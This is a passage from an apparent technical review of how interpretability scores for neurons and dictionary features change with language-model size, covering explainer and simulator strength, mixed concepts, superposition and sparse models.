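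The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The researchers repeat the test for each tenth, so a clear pattern among only the strongest examples is not enough for a high average.

The authors tried the method on 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They served as the human judges and found the intruder in 65 per cent of trials, or 78 per cent when the texts came from the most active tenth. One third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and about one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

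Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gave the same features similar scores, and its accuracy correlated with the human judges' at 0.84. The people were usually more accurate, which suggests that Claude was not using patterns too complicated for them to see, and that its scores, if anything, understate what people can understand.

Scores based on descriptions agree less closely with human intruder detection:

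| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

With only 56 features, the 95 per cent interval for the detection score runs from about 0.27 to 0.67. Even at 0.67, people could recognise many features that score badly on detection, and fail to recognise many that score well. Part of the gap comes from noise, since people saw only 10 to 20 trials for most features. Part may come from the tasks, because intruder detection and fuzzing both include highlighted tokens, which help, and detection does not.

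Example embedding, the last score in the table, is the closest counterpart to the automated test for images. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether a feature's activating texts lie closer to one another than to other texts. The score is fast to compute but agrees only moderately with people. Paulo and Belrose say this is partly because the small model's numbers tend to reflect the general context and not the token on which the feature is active.

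Intruder detection doesn't use an explainer, but it still needs a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, barely above chance, on the same features that people found fairly easy. A weak judge could make interpretability appear to decline with model size if features in larger models required subtler reading.

Paulo and Belrose used only one subject model, so their results can't show whether scores rise or fall with scale. Running their test on the Pythia models would show whether the rise that Heap and colleagues found depends on written descriptions. The test would still need a randomised control, because single-word features like the one for "Stark" would probably be easy to recognise among highlighted texts.

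### The cost and noise of human ratings

Human tests on this scale are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that human ratings of all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. Rating every unit in the 835 image models would have cost more than a billion dollars. By comparison, Choi and colleagues spent less than five cents per neuron on automated descriptions.

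Human raters can disagree often even when a study pays for many ratings. In a crowdsourced evaluation of neuron descriptions for two image models, workers judged whether photographs contained the concept in a description. Their agreement was only 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On photographs with known labels, agreement was 0.40 among workers and 0.77 among three of the researchers, so careful raters can agree much more. Three workers judged each of 180 photographs, at a cost of about $2.20 per description, and the researchers still expected an error of 20 to 25 per cent in the resulting score.

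The method of combining the answers changed which model seemed easier to describe. Using the workers' answers alone, the researchers found that the best descriptions averaged 0.126 for a convolutional network and 0.102 for a transformer. Adding an image-recognition model's estimates raised the averages to 0.180 and 0.245. The ranking of the description methods was more stable, so noisy ratings may be adequate for choosing a method but not for comparing models.

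Researchers comparing language models of different sizes could avoid some of these problems by having a few careful raters judge neurons from every model without knowing the model's size. They would need to rate about 325 neurons from each of two models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of interpretable neurons from 35 to 25 per cent. At the speed of Anthropic's raters, that would take one person about eight hours per model.

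## Experiments that change the explainer

OpenAI raised its scores by using larger explainers, and most later studies also found that stronger models write better descriptions. But weak explainers can account for the drop in scores as subject models grow only if stronger explainers raise scores more for large subject models than for small ones.

### Two explainers and two subject models

The smallest useful experiment tests two explainers on two subject models, with the same scorer and method of choosing texts in every case. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented scores.

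| Explainer | Small subject model | Large subject model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Strong, if it helps both models equally | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Strong, if weak descriptions cause most of the fall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the strong explainer raises both scores by 0.10, so the gap stays the same. In the third row, it raises the large model's score by 0.20, which removes two thirds of the gap. The remaining 0.05 could come from mixed concepts, from the measurement, or from patterns that even the strong explainer misses.

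A gap that doesn't shrink is harder to interpret, because the strong explainer may still be too weak and there may be no stronger one to try. Units with a known correct description avoid this problem, because any failure must come from the method. Atkinson and Feucht report such a test of SASC, the method that summarises short phrases. Its developers built artificial units that respond to a chosen property of the text, such as sarcasm, and SASC recovered the right description for 88 per cent of them. With noisier units or a restricted set of texts, the figure was about 67 per cent. The texts came from the same dataset as the properties, which may have made the task easier.

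### How the simulator changes the gap

A better simulator also raises scores, but it does so by multiplying them, which can make the gap between two subject models wider. Let *a* be a neuron's real activations, *p* the predictions that an ideal simulator would make from the description, and *s* the predictions of the actual simulator. An ideal simulator applies the description exactly as a careful reader would. If the actual simulator's errors are unrelated to the neuron's activations, then

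corr(*a*, *s*) = corr(*a*, *p*) × corr(*p*, *s*)

When the actual simulator's errors are uncorrelated with the activations, the measured score is the score the description would get from an ideal simulator, multiplied by the correlation between the two simulators' predictions. Let *a* be the activations, *p* the ideal simulator's predictions and *s* the actual simulator's predictions, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then *s* = *rp* + *e*, where *r* is corr(*p*, *s*) and *e* is the error, the part of *s* uncorrelated with *p*. The correlation between *a* and *s* is *r* × corr(*a*, *p*) plus the average of *a* × *e*, and that average is zero when *e* is uncorrelated with *a*.

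Suppose descriptions should score 0.60 in a small model and 0.40 in a large one. A simulator with an agreement of 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.20, a gap of 0.10. A better simulator with an agreement of 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.36, a gap of 0.18. The drop from the small model to the large one looks steeper with the better simulator, although the descriptions are the same. The ratio between the two scores is the same with both simulators, so ratios are safer than differences when two studies use different simulators.

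Results from Choi and colleagues fit this rule. They scored automated and human descriptions of the same 100 Llama neurons with two simulators:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B without extra training | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.12 |

The second simulator lowers both averages by about 38 per cent. The difference between them shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04, but their ratio hardly changes.

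The rule fails if the simulator's errors are related to the neuron. For example, the "don't stop" neuron might have the over-broad description "the word *stop*". A simulator trained on many real neurons might infer that such neurons ignore "bus stop" and predict a low value there, which would raise its score even though it misapplied the description. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that extra training could teach a simulator patterns that people would not recognise in the description. OpenAI's researchers had a similar worry in 2023 and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, checked that people prefer the descriptions that score well.

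The rule also applies to one neuron at a time, and it carries over to averages only if the simulator's agreement is unrelated to how good the descriptions are. But agreement may depend on the subject model. If neurons in larger models need subtler descriptions, a weak simulator may misapply more of them, and scores would fall with model size even if the explainer had described every neuron perfectly.

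OpenAI found that larger simulators applied descriptions better than smaller ones but worse than people. Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions of dictionary features to three scorers. Median simulation scores were 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On fuzzing, a simpler task, the 8B model scored 0.70 and the other two scored 0.76. A strong scorer therefore matters more when comparing subject models by simulation score than by fuzzing score.

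### Larger explainers

OpenAI found that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did. It also raised scores without using a larger explainer. Its researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, showed it how the neuron responded to them, and had it revise the description. This can reveal near misses like "bus stop". *NeuronScope* extends the idea to polysemantic neurons. Its agents break a broad description into parts, group the parts into separate meanings, and revise each one using the neuron's activations.

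Paulo and colleagues compared three language models and a person as explainers of dictionary features. These are the median scores:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The 70B model scores higher than the 8B model, but neither Claude nor the human scores much higher than the 70B model on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, though they had not adapted their prompts to Claude. The human has an advantage on simulation, which requires a description to identify the right tokens. That comparison covers only 100 features.

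Other changes to the procedure matter about as much as explainer size. Choosing examples from the whole range of activations, instead of only the strongest, raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the score from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made little difference.

The spread of these scores allows a rough version of the two-by-two test within a single subject model. If a stronger explainer helps most with hard features, low scores should rise more than high ones. When the 70B model replaced the 8B model as explainer, the lower and upper quartiles of detection scores both rose by 0.04, from 0.59 to 0.63 and from 0.81 to 0.85. For fuzzing, the lower quartile rose by 0.07 and the upper by 0.05. These results support the weak-explainer account only slightly, if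 at all. The lowest quarter may contain different features for each explainer, and scores near the top have less room to rise.

Paulo and colleagues give a reason to expect a growing gap. To describe a feature by the texts that activate it, an explainer has to approximate the computation that produces the feature, which may be hard when the subject model is highly capable. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, they found a feature with no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, but strengthening it makes the model write words associated with reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. Some descriptions may therefore fail because the explainer was given the wrong evidence, and a larger explainer with the same excerpts would not help much in those cases.

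### Four measures of a description

A single score can hide what a better explainer improves. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead compares six explainers on four measures.

Clarity tests whether a description is precise enough to produce activating texts. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random texts. If *q* is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly, then

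clarity = |2*q* − 1|

Clarity is 0 when a feature's activations do not distinguish the two kinds of text and 1 when they separate them completely. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Texts about belts do not activate it, so its clarity is low.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on real texts that a language model has sorted by whether they express the concept. The "belt" description scores well on responsiveness because the expression contains the word. Van der Ben and colleagues also measured purity on the same texts. A feature with several unrelated meanings scores badly on purity if the description covers only one of them.

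Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The researchers change the feature's activation by various amounts and record how often the model's writing expresses the concept. If *R*₀ is the share of such outputs with the feature switched off and *R* is the highest share at any setting, then

faithfulness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

with a minimum of 0. If the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent, faithfulness is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17.

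The explainers described dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-4o mini did the rating:

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
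| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The largest gain is between the 1B and 3B models, partly because the 1B model often failed to answer in the required format. Above 8B, responsiveness rises by only 0.05, similar to the small gains Paulo and colleagues found for detection. Clarity rises by 0.11 and shows less sign of levelling off. Stronger explainers may therefore still be writing more precise descriptions, even where detection and fuzzing scores no longer improve.

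If units in larger subject models respond to narrower conditions, the choice of measure could determine whether a better explainer appears to close the gap.

Some low scores probably have little to do with the explainer. Puri and colleagues compared neurons from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and found the lowest clarity, responsiveness and purity in layer 12. They inspected 50 neurons in that layer by hand and found that many had several unrelated meanings.

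### An explainer trained on its own successes

Choi and colleagues improved their explainer by training it rather than making it larger. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, used a simulator to select the best description of each neuron, and trained GPT-4o mini on the selected descriptions. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the trained model's selected descriptions of 8,000 neurons. This smaller explainer scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini, although it was no larger than the subject model.

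Generating several descriptions of a neuron and keeping the best one also raises scores. For one neuron, five descriptions from the same explainer scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The description that scored 0.86 listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", while two of the others mentioned technical terms. A study that used one description per neuron would probably have counted this neuron as nearly impossible to describe. The average best score rises quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly. Training the explainer reduces the number of attempts needed. The untrained GPT-4o mini would need about 150 attempts to match the best score the trained version reaches in 50.

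The human descriptions in this study came from the best of four experts. This expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, could see the simulator's scores, and wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron. The automated explainer wrote 25 per neuron and did better on 75 of the 100 neurons, or on 65 when the simulator had no extra training. OpenAI found that people write better explanations than the machine, but that did not hold under these conditions. However, the machine had about eight times as many attempts, and both worked from the strongest excerpts.

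Neurons that were hard for the explainer also tended to be hard for the expert. The difficulty may therefore lie in the neurons rather than the explainer. However, the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions, so a neuron whose description is hard to apply would get a low score whoever wrote it.

Training an explainer to maximise a score can also raise the score more than it improves the descriptions. Puri and colleagues applied their four measures to the Transluce descriptions and found that many with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. If researchers used the trained explainer as the strong explainer in a two-by-two test, a smaller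 gap on the simulation score alone would not be convincing.

### Models that describe their own activations

The explainers described so far work from excerpts of text. Another kind takes activations as input, so a model might be able to explain its own features without help from a stronger model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's existing description. SAEExplainer uses directions as input in a similar way.

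If the explainer's activations have a different width from the subject's, the explainer needs a map from one to the other. For the 70B explainer, the researchers tried a map that started from random values and one that they had first trained to match the two models' activations. They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training and on whole activations, which combine many features. They report simulation scores.

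| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject itself | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 0.446 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.406 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random map | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained map | 0.452 | 0.338 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.337 | 0.389 |

An explainer almost nine times the size of the subject model did no better than the subject at explaining features, and much worse at explaining whole activations. The pre-trained map helped the larger model considerably, and Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. For this kind of explainer, getting activations in a familiar form seems to matter more than model size.

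The 70B model's disadvantage may be weak evidence about its ability to recognise patterns, because it received the features through an imperfect map. The training descriptions also limit what any explainer could learn. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the new descriptions that a language model had judged completely unlike the existing ones. About 27 per cent were clear explainer errors, while in about 44 per cent the existing description was vague or wrong. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its published description mentions computational processes. The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

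This result weakens one argument for the weak-explainer account, that a subject model will become impossible to explain once no stronger model exists. But the experiment tests only one size of subject model, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of explainer capacity and subject complexity to future work.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed the need for existing descriptions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They make two copies of the subject model. One turns an activation into text, and the other, cut off at the layer under study, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Both copies first learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then train them to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

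The measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no closer to the original than the average activation is, and 1 if it matches the original exactly. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The researchers applied the method to three Claude models, including the large Opus 4.6. Because the explainer starts as a copy of the subject, a larger subject has a larger explainer, so comparing the three models could not separate the effect of the subject's size from that of the explainer's size.

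Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate explanation, because the two copies could in principle use a code that people misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include a penalty that helps keep the explanations readable, but they still contain false details. For example, when the input text is about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. The reconstruction score is also computed on whole activations at single tokens, so it is not comparable with simulation scores for neurons.

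### Studies that change both models

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI scaled the explainer, the simulator and the subject model one at a time. OpenAI's published summary does not include scores for weak and strong explainers on both small and large subject models. Paulo et al. and Puri et al. each compared explainers using features from one subject model.

Two of the studies of dictionary features varied both the explainer and the subject model, but neither chose explainers of clearly different strength. Delisle and Tan found almost the same rise across the Pythia models with either of their explainers, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, but an 8B explainer might have given a different result. He et al. used three explainers on two Gemma models, but the dictionary grew with the subject model.

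Puri and colleagues varied dictionary size instead of model size. They scored their own descriptions and those on Neuronpedia, a public database, for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, which gives all four combinations of description source and dictionary size. Each table cell gives the score for the smaller dictionary, then the larger one.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
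|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.66 |

The better descriptions score higher in every case but do not consistently narrow the gap. It shrinks from 0.14 to 0.11 for clarity, grows from 0.03 to 0.07 for responsiveness, and hardly changes for purity. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that they are hard for the explainer to describe precisely. The descriptions improved largely because of better prompts and cleaner text, so a more capable explainer could still narrow the gap.

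## Experiments that separate mixed concepts

Even the best explainer can't write a good short description of a neuron that has no single meaning. If mixed concepts are why OpenAI's scores fell with model size, units that each carry one concept should score about equally well in small and large models. Researchers have looked for such units in finished models and have also trained models to have them.

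### How much mixing lowers a score

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every token that expresses any of *k* concepts and 0 on all other tokens. Each concept occurs on a fraction *q* of tokens, and no two occur on the same token. The neuron's description names only one of these concepts, and the simulator predicts 1 wherever that concept occurs and 0 elsewhere.

The real activations have a variance of *kq*(1 − *kq*), and the predictions have a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Both are 1 only where the named concept occurs, so their covariance is *q* − *kq* × *q*, or *q*(1 − *kq*). The correlation is therefore

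*q*(1 − *kq*) / √(*kq*(1 − *kq*) × *q*(1 − *q*)) = √((1 − *kq*) / (*k*(1 − *q*)))

If the concepts are rare, *q* and *kq* are both close to zero, and the score is about 1/√*k*.

A similar calculation gives the detection score. Suppose half the texts activate the neuron and each concept accounts for an equal share of those texts. The scorer accepts 1/*k* of the activating texts and rejects all other texts, so its accuracy is (1 + 1/*k*) / 2.

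| Concepts in the neuron | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 44 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Adding a second concept to a neuron lowers its simulation score by 0.29, but adding an eleventh lowers it by less than 0.02. Halving the score takes four times as many concepts. If mixing were the only thing lowering scores, GPT-2 XL's neurons would need about 44 equal concepts each to produce the model's average of 0.151. Inaccurate descriptions and a weak simulator also lower that average, so the real number of concepts per neuron could be much smaller.

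Real neurons do not respond equally to all their concepts. If concept *i* occurs on a fraction *qᵢ* of tokens and produces an activation of *sᵢ*, the score for naming concept 1 is about

√(*q*₁*s*₁² / Σ *qᵢsᵢ*²)

A description that names only one of the mixed concepts scores the square root of that concept's share of the total squared activation. If Korean text and citations are equally common but produce activations of 8 and 4, the description "Korean text" scores √(64/80), or 0.89, instead of the 0.71 it would score if their activations were equal. The explainer will usually name the dominant concept because it is given the strongest examples.

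Several other simplifications make the rule too pessimistic. A description can list more than one concept, and naming two out of four instead of one raises the score from 0.50 to 0.71. Concepts that often occur together lower the score less, because a prediction based on one is partly right about the other. Top-and-random scoring includes extra examples of the dominant concept. However, the rule also leaves out weak background activity that fits no concept, and including it would lower the score.

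### Whether mixing should grow with size

A larger model probably represents more concepts than a smaller one, but it also has more neurons. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, shows that the number of concepts per neuron can depend on a model's shape. Katta assumes that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn the same features, and that performance depends on the number of parameters.

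A model's parameter count grows roughly with its number of layers times the square of its width, while its neuron count grows with layers times width. Doubling the width and quartering the number of layers therefore keeps the parameter count about the same but halves the number of neurons. If both models learn the same features, the wider one must store twice as many per neuron.

The same arithmetic is a reason to expect more mixing in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as the 8B version but only five times as many neurons. If the number of concepts grew in proportion to the parameters, each neuron would carry 1.75 times as many concepts, and scores would fall by about 24 per cent under the square-root rule. But there is no accepted way to count a model's concepts, and if their number grew less than fivefold, mixing would decrease.

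*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a reason to expect less interference in wider models. When a space of *m* dimensions holds many more than *m* directions, the squared overlap between two of them can be as low as about 1/*m*, almost regardless of how many directions there are. In a small artificial model that stores all its features this way, prediction error also fell in proportion to 1/*m*. Four families of open language models showed a similar pattern.

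The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for these language models, close to the predicted 1. But it cautions that Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the final step, which turns the model's internal state into predictions. The match doesn't show that interference causes the same trend throughout the network.

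Even if interference falls, individual neurons may not become easier to describe. If a layer stores 1,000 concepts along random directions, each neuron responds slightly to all of them. Widening the layer weakens each response but doesn't remove any, so a single concept still accounts for only about a thousandth of the neuron's activity. A sparse autoencoder could benefit from the wider layer because it uses all the neurons together, but a score for one neuron would stay low.

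A wider model may also represent concepts that a narrower one leaves out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a transition from partial to full representation at a critical width, which grows roughly with the number of features active at once. If real models are below that width, some of the added dimensions may represent new concepts instead of reducing the overlap between old ones.

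Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. For example, two concepts can lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a space of two neurons. The concepts don't overlap, but the first neuron responds to both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. This mixing could grow or shrink with model size for reasons unrelated to the number of concepts.

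Some apparent mixing may come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all of them, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. A neuron active on both river banks and savings banks might therefore look polysemantic, even though "the word *bank*" describes it well.

### Clearer directions in a finished model

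OpenAI's 2023 study included a search, credited to Leo Gao, for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the neuron activations in a layer. The search begins with random weights. GPT-4 describes the resulting direction, and the simulator predicts its activations from the description. The search then holds those predictions fixed, adjusts the weights to raise their correlation with the direction's real activations, and repeats the process with a new description.

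Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The directions' average was higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of the neurons. A correlation of 0.718 corresponds to about 52 per cent of the variance in activations, while a correlation of 0.147 corresponds to about 2 per cent.

The subject model stayed the same, so layer 10 must contain patterns that GPT-4 can describe but that individual neurons do not show clearly. This is good evidence that the explainer is not the only cause of the low neuron scores. However, the search adjusts each direction to fit its description, which partly guarantees a high score. It may also find only the simplest concepts in the layer, or the same few repeatedly. With 6,400 neuron weights to adjust, the search can match almost any predictions on a few hundred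 tokens, so the result depends on testing the directions on new texts.

Cunningham and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which learns its directions without using any descriptions. In the residual stream of a small Pythia model, they compared its features with alternatives that included single dimensions, random directions, and directions from two standard methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They scored 150 units of each kind. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions with the greatest variance, while independent component analysis finds directions whose values are as independent as possible.

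Dictionary features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer they offered little improvement. Scoring only on random texts lowered all the scores, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. The separated features were not always easy to describe, and the first five in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

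Separating the concepts does not seem to help in late layers, so mixing is probably not the only obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well there, or that late features may be harder to describe from the activating text alone.

We can learn little about neurons from the residual stream comparison, because single dimensions of the stream were no easier to describe than random directions. In the feed-forward layers, Cunningham and colleagues found many features that were easier to describe than the neurons, but many other features never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score, except in early layers. A high average for the features that could be scored could therefore come from the concepts that were easiest to separate.

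Features in the residual stream were similarly interpretable even when the dictionary had fewer features than the model had dimensions. The higher scores therefore do not by themselves show that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

### A language model with sparse neurons

A sparse autoencoder may produce interpretable features that the model does not use. Training a model so that each neuron mixes fewer concepts avoids this problem, since the neurons are part of the model's computation. Anthropic's SoLU models were an early attempt, but other concepts still seemed to be present in the neurons' weaker activations.

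Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set weaker activations to zero. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer keep their values at each token. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

For comparison, they trained dense models, which don't limit how many neurons can be active. One has as many neurons as the sparse model, and another has fewer but predicts text about as well. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons from each model, then scored the descriptions in a detection test with 10 activating and 10 non-activating texts per neuron.

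| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense model with equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model with equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the rise from 0.605 for the dense model to 0.866 for the sparse model as a 43 per cent improvement. The improvement is much larger when measured from the chance score of 0.5, because the dense model is only 0.105 above chance and the sparse model is 0.366 above it. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model by hand, and each had a recognisable meaning, such as loud sounds or the moral lesson at the end of a story.

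The higher score may come partly from removing weak responses, not just from separating concepts. The average sparse neuron is active on about one token in 1,000, and its weakest responses have disappeared. Those responses would be hard to describe even in a neuron with one meaning. The test doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

Among the dense models, increasing the number of neurons 32-fold raised the score from 0.565 to 0.667, although the intervals just touch. This is the opposite of OpenAI's trend, but these models all had the same number of layers and were trained on the same children's stories, which contain a limited range of concepts. A model that also learned more concepts as it grew might not show the same improvement.

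### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

Korznikov and colleagues also produced mixed neurons deliberately. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same outputs as one layer of 8,192 neurons in the sparse model. They then checked which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron was.

About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". A dense neuron's connections also resembled a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' connections, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

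These numbers are consistent with each other. If a layer stores *r* concepts per neuron and spreads each one over *s* neurons, an average neuron takes part in *r* × *s* concepts. Here *r* is 8 and *s* is about 20, which gives about 160. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that larger models used fewer neurons, on average, for the properties it tested. If *s* falls with scale in this way, neurons become more mixed only if *r* rises by a larger factor than *s* falls.

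If all 150 concepts counted equally, a description that named one of them would score barely above 0.5 on detection. The dense language model with 1,024 neurons per layer scored 0.605. The figures may differ because this model is a different network from the compressed layer. A few concepts may also cause most of a neuron's strong activations, and the test chose strongly activating texts more often. In that case, the number of concepts in a neuron would predict its score poorly.

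The compression experiment is unusually direct evidence that having too few neurons can cause a layer trained on natural language to mix concepts, but it used only one ratio of sparse to dense neurons. Compressing the same layer into 512, 2,048 and 4,096 neurons, and scoring descriptions each time, would show how quickly scores fall as mixing increases.

Sparse neurons need not make a model much worse at predicting text. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the prediction error *L* as

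*L* = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Here *M* is the number of neurons relative to the model's width, and *K* is the number that may be active. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the error, but multiplying *M* by about 2.3 offsets the increase, at least on these simple stories.

### Sparse connections and larger models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models with sparse connections instead of sparse activity. Most of the weights between parts of the model are zero, so each part has fewer inputs for a person to trace.

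The researchers measured interpretability by the size of a circuit, the part of the model that remains after they remove everything a task does not need. They counted smaller circuits as more interpretable. In one task, the model completes a piece of Python code with the right type of quotation mark. For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between circuit size and capability.

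*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also measures circuit size. Unlike a description score, this doesn't measure how well anyone can describe what each part responds to, so a small circuit could have parts that nobody can describe and a large one could consist of simple parts. The result is still relevant because it shows that a larger model need not be harder to understand when training favours a simple structure. It doesn't cover the neurons of larger models trained without that restriction.

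### Guide Labs and a fixed list of concepts

Guide Labs goes further by giving the model its concepts in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method and results. Guide Labs develops such models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they become easier to understand with scale.

The company first labelled its training text with a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts. It then added a concept module just before the step that predicts tokens. The module divides the model's internal state *h* into three parts:

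*h* = *n* + *u* + *r*

The part *n* comes from the named concepts on the list, *u* comes from additional concepts the model discovers, and *r* is the remainder. Each part contributes separately to the score of every possible output token, and these contributions add up to the total score.

Madsen and colleagues define four measures, two of which are concept loss and concept independence loss. Concept loss is the error in predicting which listed concepts occur in a new passage. Concept independence loss measures the linear relationship between *n* and *u*, which should be weak if they carry different information. Lower values are better for both.

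Concept contribution is the share of an output score that comes through the concept module. If *n_y*, *u_y* and *r_y* are the contributions to the score of token *y*, it equals

(|*n_y*| + |*u_y*|) / (|*n_y*| + |*u_y*| + |*r_y*|)

Known concept alignment is a language model's 1-to-5 rating of how well a known concept's name and description match the tokens that the concept makes more likely. Higher values are better for both measures.

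The researchers trained two types of model at four levels of computing power. One type predicts the next token, and the other fills in masked tokens. At each level, they tried four to six combinations of model size and amount of training text. They fitted each measure *m* first to total compute *C*, then to the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *AC*^(−β)

*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A_P* *P*^(−α) + *A_D* *D*^(−β))

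The measure approaches the constant *e* as scale grows without limit, and the other constants determine how quickly. The sign is positive for measures that should fall and negative for those that should rise.

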